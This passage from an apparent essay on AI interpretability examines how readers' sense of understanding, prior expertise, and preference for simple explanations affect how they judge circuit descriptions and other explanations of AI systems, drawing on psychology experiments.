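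The ambiguity is dangerous for someone overseeing an AI system. Suppose a reviewer reads that a circuit "detects requests about security". The reviewer knows what the circuit is for, and may reasonably report understanding it. But whether the circuit will respond to an oddly worded request depends on how it works. A reviewer who doesn't notice the difference may approve a model knowing only what the circuit is for, which is easier to learn.

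All of these experiments measure changes in how people rate their own understanding. A person can lower their rating from 5 to 4 and still give an excellent explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper, distinguishes understanding, which it treats as an ability, from the sense of understanding. To show that someone has the sense without the ability, a researcher has to measure both.

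### When the mechanism is an AI model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) did both in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Their participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A model used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependants, to estimate the risk that they would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and this one had 100. It was far simpler than a modern language model but still too complicated for anyone to follow by reading the trees.

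The explanations used SHAP, a common method that gives each fact a number showing how far it moved a prediction from the average. The average risk was 32 per cent. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points, so the interface shaded that cell blue. It used red for facts that raised the estimate and left out effects smaller than one point. These explanations are compressed because they reduce 100 trees to a few coloured cells. They also hide interactions, in which the effect of one fact depends on another.

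Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people from a university mailing list, supervised by a moderator over video, and 107 unsupervised online crowd workers. Participants could look through 16 loan requests at a time, call up new ones and change a borrower's details to see how the prediction changed. They then wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their score. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how much particular values mattered and how they interacted.

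| Stage | Supervised participants | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the crowd workers' sense of understanding by 0.42 points, but by the end it had fallen well below its level before they saw any explanation.

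Their scores suggest that the early ratings were too high. Six questions asked people to choose one of five ranges for the predicted risk, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Someone guessing at random would get 1.86 right on average. The supervised group got 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, so people had learned only a little about the model.

This is the sceptics' most direct evidence from an AI system, but it has two weaknesses. Nobody took the prediction test before seeing the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations improved people's predictions. Their ability might have risen modestly along with their confidence. Also, the last drop in ratings came just after most people had learned that they had failed a test. It is sensible to lower one's rating at that point, and people might do the same after any hard test.

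Asking people to explain what they have read can make them more realistic about how well they understand it, but this worked better under supervision. Among supervised participants, 48 per cent lowered their rating after writing an explanation. Only 25 per cent of the crowd workers did, and their average rating hardly moved. The crowd workers had spent less time exploring the model (3.8 minutes against 9.8) and less time writing. They were also more confident in their predictions than the supervised group, even though their answers were further from the truth. Most people who read an explanation at work have no moderator watching them, so the crowd workers may be the better guide to how they would respond.

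Asking people for explanations can also make them harder to persuade. Humiston found that people who had just struggled to explain a policy changed their positions less in response to an argument about it than people who had not tried to explain it. Humiston had expected the opposite. Whether engineers would react the same way after trying to explain an AI system is unknown, but it would be unfortunate if they did, since the exercise is meant to make reviewers humbler.

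Recent research on AI explanations often starts from the illusion. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) calls it the key bias behind people's misreadings and proposes pairing explanations so that one covers what the other leaves unspecified. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) traces how users reason about what an explanation doesn't cover. According to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), people mistake the feeling of understanding for an ability to intervene, and so overestimate the value of the explanation. These papers extend the argument, but none repeats Chromik and colleagues' sequence of ratings and tests.

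*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a newer result that goes the other way. In the study, people judged loan applications with different kinds of help from an AI system. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how an application would have to differ for the prediction to change, reported understanding their explanations less well than people who saw which features had mattered. They also reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who had the AI's help without explanations. So explanations can also make people feel they understand less, and the format seems to matter.

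### Researchers as readers

Several authors doubt that expertise gives much protection against a false sense of understanding, which matters because the people who read circuit diagrams today are mostly researchers rather than crowd workers. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that psychologists have a "folk understanding bias", in which a simplistic explanation convinces them that they understand something complex. It attributes this partly to the limits of human cognition and partly to how psychologists design and analyse experiments.

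Messeri and Crockett extend the worry to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), arguing that scientists who rely on AI tools may produce more while understanding less. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, they describe two others. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they forget that AI tools reflect the standpoints of their makers and those in their training data.

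Their argument is about using AI to study the world, and it rests on earlier studies rather than a new experiment. It still applies to interpretability, where researchers increasingly use one AI system to describe another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, had a language model write the rules for when each weight matters. The illusion of exploratory breadth also has a counterpart in interpretability. A team that looks only for behaviours with small circuits may come to believe that small circuits account for most of what a network does.

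*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. It predicts that illusions of understanding will increase as such answers become easier to get.

Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every scientific explanation leaves something out, so incompleteness alone can't show that scientists are deceiving themselves. Scientists can keep their confidence in check by treating explanations as provisional and by using preregistration and formal models to find where those explanations fail. Keil (2010), who helped discover the illusion, argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists may be more like laypeople than they think. He thinks science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand.

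Some interpretability work already includes checks of this kind. For example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict failures. Someone who only reads about the circuit afterwards has made no such prediction, but may feel just as sure that they understand it.

A shallow explanation can still be useful. In work on science teaching, Chuey, Lockhart and Keil accept that children and adults are bad at remembering how mechanisms work, but argue that people still keep something of value after they forget the details. A manager who has forgotten every node in a circuit might still remember that the model's method fails on long inputs.

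### Whether brevity is the cause

The sceptics' evidence doesn't show that longer explanations would have left people less overconfident. Rozenblit and Keil, Mills and Keil, and Meyers and colleagues didn't compare short explanations with long ones, and Chromik and colleagues showed everyone the same interface. Their studies do show that people can be overconfident about mechanisms, and in one case about a model whose explanation they had just seen.

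Experiments on explanations in psychology test this more directly, and they mostly suggest that brevity is not what makes people feel they understand. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. The bad ones mostly restated the finding. Some versions also included a statement about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic.

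*Full Stimulus Set for Study 1*, the materials for an experiment of this type, includes a finding that babies who watch a hand put two dolls behind a screen look longer when the screen drops to reveal only one. Saying that they look longer because a single doll holds their attention for more time would explain almost nothing. Adding that scans show activity in a brain area involved in attention would make the explanation sound more scientific without improving it.

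Weisberg and colleagues found that laypeople were more satisfied with explanations that mentioned the brain, especially when the explanations were bad. Students who had taken a neuroscience course responded much as laypeople did, but neuroscience experts were not misled. The irrelevant statements about the brain made the explanations longer, so the misleading versions were less compressed.

Explanations with neuroscience might have appealed to people because they were longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), one of the few studies of this kind to examine length separately. Length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying, independently of the other. If satisfaction is a rough guide to felt understanding, the effect of length is the opposite of what the sceptics would predict.

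Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor offer the sceptics better support in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016). They found that people preferred explanations that referred to smaller parts or more fundamental processes, even when that information was irrelevant, and that this was true in several sciences, not only neuroscience. A circuit diagram also refers to smaller parts, so the sceptics may be right to distrust the feeling of understanding it gives people. But they may be wrong to attribute that feeling to brevity, since a long account full of neurons and attention heads could produce it too. In *Jargon Jinx*, McCarthy and Keil report an early bias towards opaque explanations, which also suggests that an explanation need not be short or simple to impress people.

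Satisfaction and felt understanding are not quite the same, however. A reader can be impressed by a long explanation and know that they didn't follow it. That seems less likely with a simple one, and here the sceptics have some evidence of their own. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read real articles about science. People agreed more with the claims, and were more confident in their own judgement of them, after reading articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts. The two kinds of article also differed in vocabulary and style, so it is unclear how much of the extra confidence came from leaving things out.

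## The case that the right length depends on the reader

Some researchers think a description is compact only for someone who already knows its vocabulary, whereas both cases so far treat length as a property of the explanation itself. To a chess player, "castled kingside" gives the positions of a king and a rook and suggests where three pawns are. Anyone else would need a paragraph to learn the same thing. On this view, an explanation should leave out what its reader already knows and spell out anything else it relies on.

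Some definitions of interpretability include the reader. *GFGE* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and points out that two people may take different meanings from the same display. Most of the evidence that the right length depends on the reader comes from older experiments comparing experts with beginners.

### What a chess master sees in five seconds

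In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. Some positions came from the middle of real games between advanced players, with 24 to 26 pieces left. In others, the researchers had moved the pieces to random squares.

On the real positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. On the random positions, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner did on real ones. So the master's advantage depended on the pieces being arranged as they are in real games, not on a better memory in general. The master also complained that a few of the real positions looked "unreasonable".

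Chase and Simon explain this with chunks, which are groups of items that a person holds in mind as one unit. Everyone can hold only a few units at once, but a master's units contain more pieces. To find the chunks, the researchers filmed the players and timed the gap before the players put down each piece. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other or they formed a row of pawns. After longer gaps, the next piece was related to the last one not much more often than by chance.

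In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk held 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Chase and Simon examined 77 of the master's chunks and found that 60 were standard patterns: chains of pawns, castled kings with their surrounding pieces, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

They suggest that players hold only a label for each chunk in mind and keep its contents in long-term memory. A rough calculation shows how much this could reduce what they hold in mind. There are 12 kinds of chess piece across both colours, and 64 squares, so specifying one piece and its square takes log₂(12 × 64), or about 9.6 bits. Four pieces take about 38 bits. A common estimate is that a master knows around 50,000 chunks, each tied to particular squares, so a label for one of them takes only 15.6 bits. But the label is useless to anyone who doesn't know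 what it stands for, and writing out 50,000 four-piece chunks would take about 1.9 million bits. Even a master knows few chunks that match a random board.

The study tested only three players, and one of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled more chunks (7.7 per middle-game position, against 5.7 and 5.3 for the others) as well as larger ones. Researchers who later combined many experiments also found that strong players keep some advantage on random boards. This is probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance, which fits the idea of chunks fairly well.

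If circuit diagrams work the same way, an experienced interpretability researcher may recognize a familiar arrangement of parts at a glance, while a newcomer sees a dozen separate boxes. A count of nodes and edges would not capture this difference.

### The same words, different knowledge

People can remember a chess position without understanding it, so recall is only indirect evidence of understanding. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) came closer to testing understanding itself. Eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. They had no pencil and paper, so they could not work out the answers first.

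The PhD students and the undergraduates made about the same number of groups (8.4 and 8.6 on average). The undergraduates tended to group problems that mentioned the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the PhD students grouped problems by the law of physics that would solve them. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they had to work out which law applied.

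Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the 20 problems by the objects in them, and a physics professor sorted them by law. A fourth-year physics student sorted them by law but split the force problems by object.

In another study, two experts and two novices had three minutes to say everything they could about each of 20 labels, such as "inclined plane". One expert and one novice mentioned conservation of energy. The expert gave it as a method, along with the conditions for using it, while the novice mentioned it at the very end as one more fact about inclined planes. The phrase therefore summed up a solution for the expert but not for the novice, who might not have noticed that anything was missing.

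Experts seem to infer more than novices from mostly the same words. When Chi and colleagues asked eight experts and eight novices to circle the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, the two groups mostly chose the same ones, and the experts circled fewer. If a problem described something that started moving and later stopped, for example, an expert could recognise a "before and after" situation, which suggested a conservation law.

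Most of the follow-up studies had only a few participants. They also compared people with very different amounts of practice, so their results can't show whether a longer explanation would have let the novices catch up.

### When extra explanation gets in the way

Research on teaching suggests that giving everyone the longer version can hinder experts, who may not be able to simply skip what they already know. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes how support that helps beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, as they learn more. The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. Beginners need the support because they have little knowledge with which to organise the material. More knowledgeable learners still have to read the extra material and match it to what they know, which takes effort they could have used elsewhere.

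In a standard example, beginners learn best from a technical diagram when the explanatory text is on the diagram itself, next to the parts it describes. As they gain experience, they learn best from the diagram alone. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education*, a 2026 tutorial, cites a similar result for animations, where added text helped novices but experts did better without it. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, a 2023 literature review, concludes that repeating information seems to help novices and impede people who already know a lot.

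The best version can also depend on the reader when the amount of information stays the same. *The Effects of Temporal Contiguity and Expertise on Acquisition of Tactical Movements* describes a 2020 experiment in which experts and novices learned a basketball system from a video clip and a spoken explanation. The researchers tested five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Order |
|---|---|
| Whole clip and whole explanation | Both at once |
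| Whole clip and whole explanation | Video first |
| Whole clip and whole explanation | Speech first |
| Short segments in alternation | Video first |
| Short segments in alternation | Speech first |

Novices benefited most from seeing the clip and hearing the explanation at the same time, on a measure that combined learning and mental effort. When the full clip and full explanation came separately, novices did better with the speech first. Experts benefited more from the short alternating segments. All five versions contained the same material, so measuring length would not have distinguished them.

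The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises. The meta-analysis combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support, by 0.428. If scores are normally distributed, the average beginner with high support would do better than about 69 per cent of beginners with low support, and the average knowledgeable learner with low support would do better than about 67 per cent of similar learners with high support.

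The effects are medium-sized, and they reverse which kind of teaching is better. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, so it may well apply to adults reading technical explanations. But support can mean worked examples or a more structured lesson as well as extra words, so the meta-analysis supports the claim that the right explanation depends on prior knowledge more strongly than the claim that the right length does.

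Kalyuga also uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of the particular task rather than high professional standing, so an engineer with twenty years' experience may still be a novice at reading circuits.

### Readers with and without a background in AI

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed giving the same explanation to different kinds of people, such as engineers and lay passengers of self-driving cars, to see how their backgrounds affected their interpretations. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) ran such a study with simulated robots. They recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 53 crowd workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming.

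All the participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in everyday language, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves ("I will stand still"). The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, which were the system's estimates of how good each possible move was. Of the three explanations, the numbers were the closest to what determined the moves, but they didn't show why one move scored higher than another.

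Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including understandability and intelligence, and explained their rankings. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the bare announcements, but they judged the robot that gave numbers more intelligent than the one that gave announcements. Many assumed that the numbers came from a sound algorithm or would be useful for debugging, though few worked out what they meant. Some crowd workers were impressed for nearly the opposite reason, and one wrote that they had judged the robot intelligent because they couldn't understand its output.

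The crowd workers also found more meaning in the bare announcements than Ehsan and colleagues had intended. They took the announcements as a sign that the robot was working properly, because its actions matched them. But a robot can also announce a mistake and then make it, such as moving right and falling into the lava.

Overall, the students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were about twice the crowd workers' odds, and their odds of ranking the announcements higher were about half. But despite their different backgrounds, both groups' top choice was the robot that gave reasons. Those reasons did not describe how the robot chose its moves, because they came from a program trained to produce plausible justifications like those a person might give for the same move.

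Ehsan and colleagues' results concern people's preferences and their sense of understanding, because the study did not ask anyone to predict what a robot would do next. The two groups also differed in other ways, since one consisted of students and the other of crowd workers. Still, the comments give good reason to doubt that technical training protects people from misreading an explanation. *Sensible AI* (2022) likewise cites earlier work in which experience with machine learning gave people fixed expectations, leading some to rely on explanations too much and others too little.

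### Explanation as two-way communication

Both groups made sense of the numbers using ideas they already had. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) formally describes this kind of problem as one of communication. A machine and a person observe the same thing, such as an image, and each represents it using its own concepts. The person has names for their concepts, and communication is possible if those names can apply to the machine's concepts with the same, or nearly the same, meaning.

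Suppose researchers call a feature "anger" because it is active on angry emails, but it is also active on cheerful messages written in capitals. A reader who sees "anger" in a circuit diagram will make wrong predictions about those messages, however short and simple the diagram is.

People can address such a mismatch by rewriting the explanation in concepts the reader already has, which is easier for the reader but may lose accuracy if the network relies on something nobody has named. They can also teach the reader a new concept that matches the network's, which takes time.

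*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which is about AI systems that plan sequences of actions, treats explanation as choosing which facts to tell a person. It breaks the system's model of its task into separate facts and considers how learning each one would change the person's own model of the system. Telling the person a fact they already know adds little, even if the system depends on it heavily. The system might sometimes also change its behaviour so that there is less to explain.

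The explainer also needs information from the reader. In interviews for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), people who worked with machine learning in industry described dialogues, among colleagues or between a person and a model, that often ended in misinterpretation. Some wanted to know why a model disagreed with their own understanding of a problem, which nobody can explain without first finding out what that understanding is. One interviewee in healthcare wanted "interpretability for everyone", meaning both medical experts and machine-learning practitioners, but a single text is unlikely to suit both.

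### One circuit in ten words and in eighty

OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit makes a convenient example. A specialist might describe it to a colleague in ten words:

> Head keys on quote-detector neuron; value carries quote-type to output.

Here is the same circuit in eighty words, for someone who has never studied neural networks:

> The network must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One small unit is active at any opening mark. A second unit gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. Later, a part that moves information around the text uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's number to the end. A positive number there makes a double mark more likely than a single one.

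Each reader can answer a basic question about the circuit after reading the version written for them. Both could predict that changing the number at a double mark from positive to negative would make the network tend to close the text with a single mark.

The specialist can also use the ten words to answer questions the words don't mention. In an attention head, a key determines how strongly the head responds to a position in the text, and a value is what the head copies from there. If several positions match, the head copies a weighted average of their values. A specialist would think of testing a line of code that contains an earlier string with the other kind of mark, because the two signals might partly cancel out. A reader of the plain version learns that the network locates the opening mark, but has no particular reason to suspect that this could go wrong.

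If the two readers swap versions, the specialist has to read eight times as many words to get the same idea, and the newcomer learns almost nothing from the ten words but realizes this. A programmer who has never studied neural networks may be worse off than the newcomer, because programmers use "key" and "value" for a table in which each key returns exactly one value. They could read the sentence comfortably and wrongly conclude that the head never mixes signals.

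This is only an illustration, and a better plain version could mention the averaging in about twenty more words. A newcomer looking for failures probably needs those words, but one who only wants to know what the circuit does can manage without them.

### Measuring length for a particular reader

Defenders of compression have a good reply, which is to measure length relative to the reader. They can count the text plus an explanation of any concepts it needs and the reader lacks, much like the interpretation complexity of Gauderis and colleagues. A specialist needs almost no added explanation, so the ten words really are short. A newcomer needs so much that the eighty words may be the shorter explanation overall. On this account, the shortest faithful description is still the best one, provided that the measure includes everything the reader has to learn.

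The best choice also depends on how much someone will read. Suppose a newcomer could learn the four technical terms in the specialist version (head, key, value and neuron) from 120 words of definitions, and that every circuit takes ten words in notation or eighty in plain language. The plain version is shorter for one circuit, at 80 words against 130 for the notation and definitions, but longer for two, at 160 words against 140.

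Definitions alone won't give a newcomer a specialist's grasp of the terms. If proper training took as much effort as reading 7,000 words, the notation would save a reader effort overall only after 100 circuits. It is probably worth learning for an auditor who reads circuits every week, but not for a manager who will read only one.

The reply turns much of the disagreement into a question of measurement, but it loses one of the main advantages of description length, that a computer can calculate it without asking anybody. It could also make the compression view impossible to test, because whenever people failed to understand a short explanation, a defender could say that it must have been long for those readers. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure what readers already know, then predict which description they will understand better.

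Job titles and self-ratings would be poor measures of whether someone can interpret a particular display, and a general test of AI knowledge does not establish it either. Ehsan and colleagues also used a knowledge test, on which the AI students averaged 4.73 out of 5 and the crowd workers 0.91, but many of the students still read too much into the numbers they were shown.

The chess and physics experiments suggest more specific tests. Researchers could show people real and scrambled circuit diagrams for a few seconds and ask them to redraw both. Someone who did much better on the real ones would probably have chunks for them. Researchers could also ask people to sort circuits, to see whether they group them by subject, such as quotation marks or brackets, or by mechanism, such as copying or averaging. Finally, they could ask people what a term like "attention head" would lead them to check,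 because the physics novice could name a law without treating it as a method.

Such tests would cover only a few concepts, and the results would go out of date as people learned. Learning & the Brain similarly warns teachers that research can't give them step-by-step rules, because prior knowledge is a continuum with no exact line between beginners and experts. Automated tools that compare thousands of candidate circuits also can't test a reader on each one. They would need a model of the reader to estimate how long each circuit's description would be for that person, and errors in the model could lead them to choose the wrong circuit.

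## Why people prefer simpler explanations

People tend to judge explanations with fewer causes as better or more probable. Psychologists call this a simplicity preference. If it usually favors true explanations, an engineer who prefers the simpler of two explanations of an AI system will usually be choosing the correct one, but if it reflects how easy an explanation is to read, the engineer learns very little about the system from that preference.

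These possibilities are hard to separate because one cause is usually more probable than several. In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant over the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. But Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, calculated from the participants' own ratings that the three-part explanation was less probable, as were the equivalent explanations in the other scenarios. Participants may therefore have preferred the simpler explanations because they were more probable.

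### One disease or two

Lombrozo invented diseases on an alien planet so that participants could not rely on what they knew about real illnesses. They played a doctor whose patient, Treda, had sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Lombrozo asked participants for the "most satisfying" explanation of Treda's symptoms.

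The first experiment had 48 participants, divided between two versions. In the version above, which gave no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. In the other version, two diseases each caused both symptoms, and 92 per cent chose the more common one. So people cared about both simplicity and probability. When Lombrozo asked the first group for their reasons, 17 per cent mentioned simplicity, 39 per cent said that one disease was enough, and 39 per cent said that one disease was more probable than two. The last answer makes sense if all three diseases are about equally rare.

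In the second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 new participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The disease that explained everything always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two varied between groups. Suppose 268 aliens have one of those two diseases and 280 have the other. If the diseases are independent, about 100 aliens have both (268 × 280 ÷ 750), so the complex explanation is twice as probable as the simple one.

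A third experiment, with 108 people, used the same proportions but no written figures. Participants watched screens of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease. Here are the percentages who still chose the single disease:

| Probability of the single disease against the pair | Figures on paper | Cases on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% | not tested |
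| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

People took the numbers into account, but they started out favouring the single disease. Lombrozo compared them with an ideal reasoner who chooses each answer as often as it is likely to be true. When the odds of the single disease were 1 to 2, this reasoner would choose it a third of the time, but 67 per cent of participants chose it. They behaved as if the single disease had begun with a fourfold advantage, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into 4 to 2.

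Across all eight groups in the second experiment, the estimated advantage was also about four (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The complex explanation had to be roughly four times as probable as the simple one before people were equally likely to choose either. Most of them could have done the calculation, since 69 per cent solved a separate problem that needed the same multiplication. But those who solved it were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the two-disease explanation.

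People who preferred the simpler explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was. At the end of the third experiment, Lombrozo asked people how common each disease was. The single disease had appeared in 5 of 75 aliens, or about 7 per cent. When the pair was twice as probable, people who chose the pair put the single disease at 8 per cent on average, and people who chose the single disease put it at 19 per cent. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 10 and 29 per cent. This second difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference was clear when the two conditions were combined. The two groups did not differ reliably in their estimates for the other diseases, so the people who chose the single disease were not just worse at estimating.

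Most of the preference disappeared when people were told how many aliens had both diseases, but not when they were only asked to think about probability. In a fourth experiment, Lombrozo used odds of 2 to 3 and told people that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent in the second experiment. Another group did not get this figure, but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In that group, 46 per cent chose the single disease, which was not reliably different from 61 per cent.

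Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to estimate probability when they have no clear figure for it. This is reasonable when causes are rare, but a four-to-one advantage for the simpler explanation is too large when people can see the base rates. People comparing two explanations of a neural network seldom have base rates, so they may rely on simplicity even more.

### Causes that nothing else explains

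Lombrozo's first experiments could not show which causes people count. An explanation may mention a disease that another disease in the same explanation has caused, and people might or might not treat that as an extra cause. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested this with diseases that could cause one another:

```
             Hummel's disease
              ↙            ↘
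   Morad's disease    Tritchet's disease
              ↘            ↙
     itchy flippets and purple spots
```

Morad's and Tritchet's diseases together always cause the symptoms. An alien can develop the two separately, or Hummel's disease can cause both. Participants chose between these two histories. Others saw a chain with only two diseases, in which Hummel's could cause Tritchet's and Tritchet's alone caused the symptoms. The results were:

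| Arrangement | Explanation | All causes | Unexplained causes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, as drawn | Hummel's caused the other two | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond, as drawn | The other two arose separately | 2 | 2 | 17% |
| Chain | Hummel's caused Tritchet's | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain | Tritchet's arose by itself | 1 | 1 | 56% |

People strongly preferred the longer explanation in the diamond, where it left one disease unexplained and the shorter one left two. They were about evenly split in the chain, where both explanations left one disease unexplained. If people counted every cause, they would have preferred the shorter explanation in both arrangements.

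This analysis included only 36 people, and they might have been thinking about probability, since catching two diseases separately sounds like a coincidence. Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed 291 other people a sample of 120 aliens, with each alien's diseases marked. In the diamond, people still chose Hummel's disease more often than the sample justified, as if they had started out thinking it was 69 per cent likely, even when the sample contained two or three times as many aliens whose diseases had arisen separately. In the chain, their choices matched the frequencies in the sample.

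People's preferences may not match what they call simple. In this second experiment, 25 people gave simplicity as their reason, and 22 of them had chosen the explanation that mentioned fewer diseases. Most people who chose Hummel's disease in the diamond gave a reason other than simplicity. A survey that asked people whether they like simple explanations could easily miss this mismatch.

Pacer and Lombrozo also tested whether choosing an explanation changes what people remember. They asked some participants to estimate the frequencies before explaining Treda's symptoms and others to estimate them after. When the evidence did not favour Hummel's disease, people who chose it exaggerated the support for it more if they had chosen before estimating the frequencies. Committing to an explanation therefore caused at least part of the distortion, which Lombrozo's earlier experiment could only suggest.

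Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people count unexplained causes because a cause at the top of the diagram is an efficient way to store and pass on information. A doctor who knows that an alien has Hummel's disease can predict the other two and may be able to prevent them by treating it.

If this is right, the preference should weaken when Hummel's disease rarely leads to the others. In a fourth experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo varied how strongly the diseases were linked but kept the odds between the two explanations at 2 to 1 against Hummel's. People chose Hummel's more often when the link was stronger. This supports a version of the compression view in which people value explanations where a lot follows from few starting points. Such an explanation can have more parts than its rival. One weakness is that only 43 to 57 per cent of the people recruited for each experiment passed the reading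 checks, so the results describe fairly careful readers.

### Ignoring what an explanation rules out

A museum's old clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would make it run slow and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours. Someone who blames the spring-plugs may mean that the gears and winding are fine, or may leave that open. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2024) call an explanation "atheist" if it says the other causes are absent and "agnostic" if it takes no position on them. Across three studies with 982 people, they examined whether people treat atheist explanations as if they were agnostic.

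The difference matters most when the causes are common. Suppose that the three faults are independent and always produce their effects. If each is present in 20 per cent of clocks, or in 80 per cent, the probabilities are:

| How common each fault is | Absent faults | Spring-plugs only | Gears and winding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ignored | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 5 to 1 |
| 20% | Counted | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% | 4 to 1 |
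| 80% | Ignored | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 5 to 4 |
| 80% | Counted | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% | 1 to 4 |

When faults are rare, the single fault is more probable either way, so ignoring the absent ones does no harm. When faults are common, a part in good order is the unusual thing. The simple explanation needs two such parts and the complex explanation needs only one, which makes the complex explanation four times as probable. (A table in the preprint seems to have the preference labels for the 80 per cent case the wrong way round. The arithmetic and the rest of the paper agree with the figures here.)

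In the first study, 291 people compared explanations that stated which faults were absent. They answered on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour the simple explanation. Someone who reasoned correctly would favour the simple explanation when faults were rare and the complex one just as strongly when faults were common. The average answer was 1.84 when faults were rare and 1.13 when they were common, so on average people still preferred the simple explanation when it was a quarter as probable as the complex one. Among those whose answers allowed a comparison, 43 per cent favoured the simple explanation throughout and only 14 per cent switched correctly.

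The second study used a puzzle in which the absent causes changed the result. Machine A takes 4 ounces of oil, and machines B and C take 2 ounces each. One day exactly 4 ounces are gone from the store. Workers must have refilled either A alone or both B and C, because refilling all three would have taken 8 ounces. In this puzzle, 34 per cent of people correctly switched from favouring A when refills were rare to favouring B and C when refills were common, compared with 16 per cent for similar puzzles in which the absent causes made no difference. But 52 per cent still favoured the single machine in both cases. When people wrote their own explanations of puzzles like this one, only 23 per cent of the explanations mentioned anything that had not happened.

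In their third study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo removed the average bias by giving each absence a name and an effect. In one version, a machine was either on or off. In the other, it was in either high-power mode or low-power mode, which still used a little electricity. When the machine had named modes, people's average answer went from 2.19 when high power was rare to −1.89 when it was common, almost exactly the reversal that the arithmetic requires. When it was just on or off, the average went from 2.52 to −0.90.

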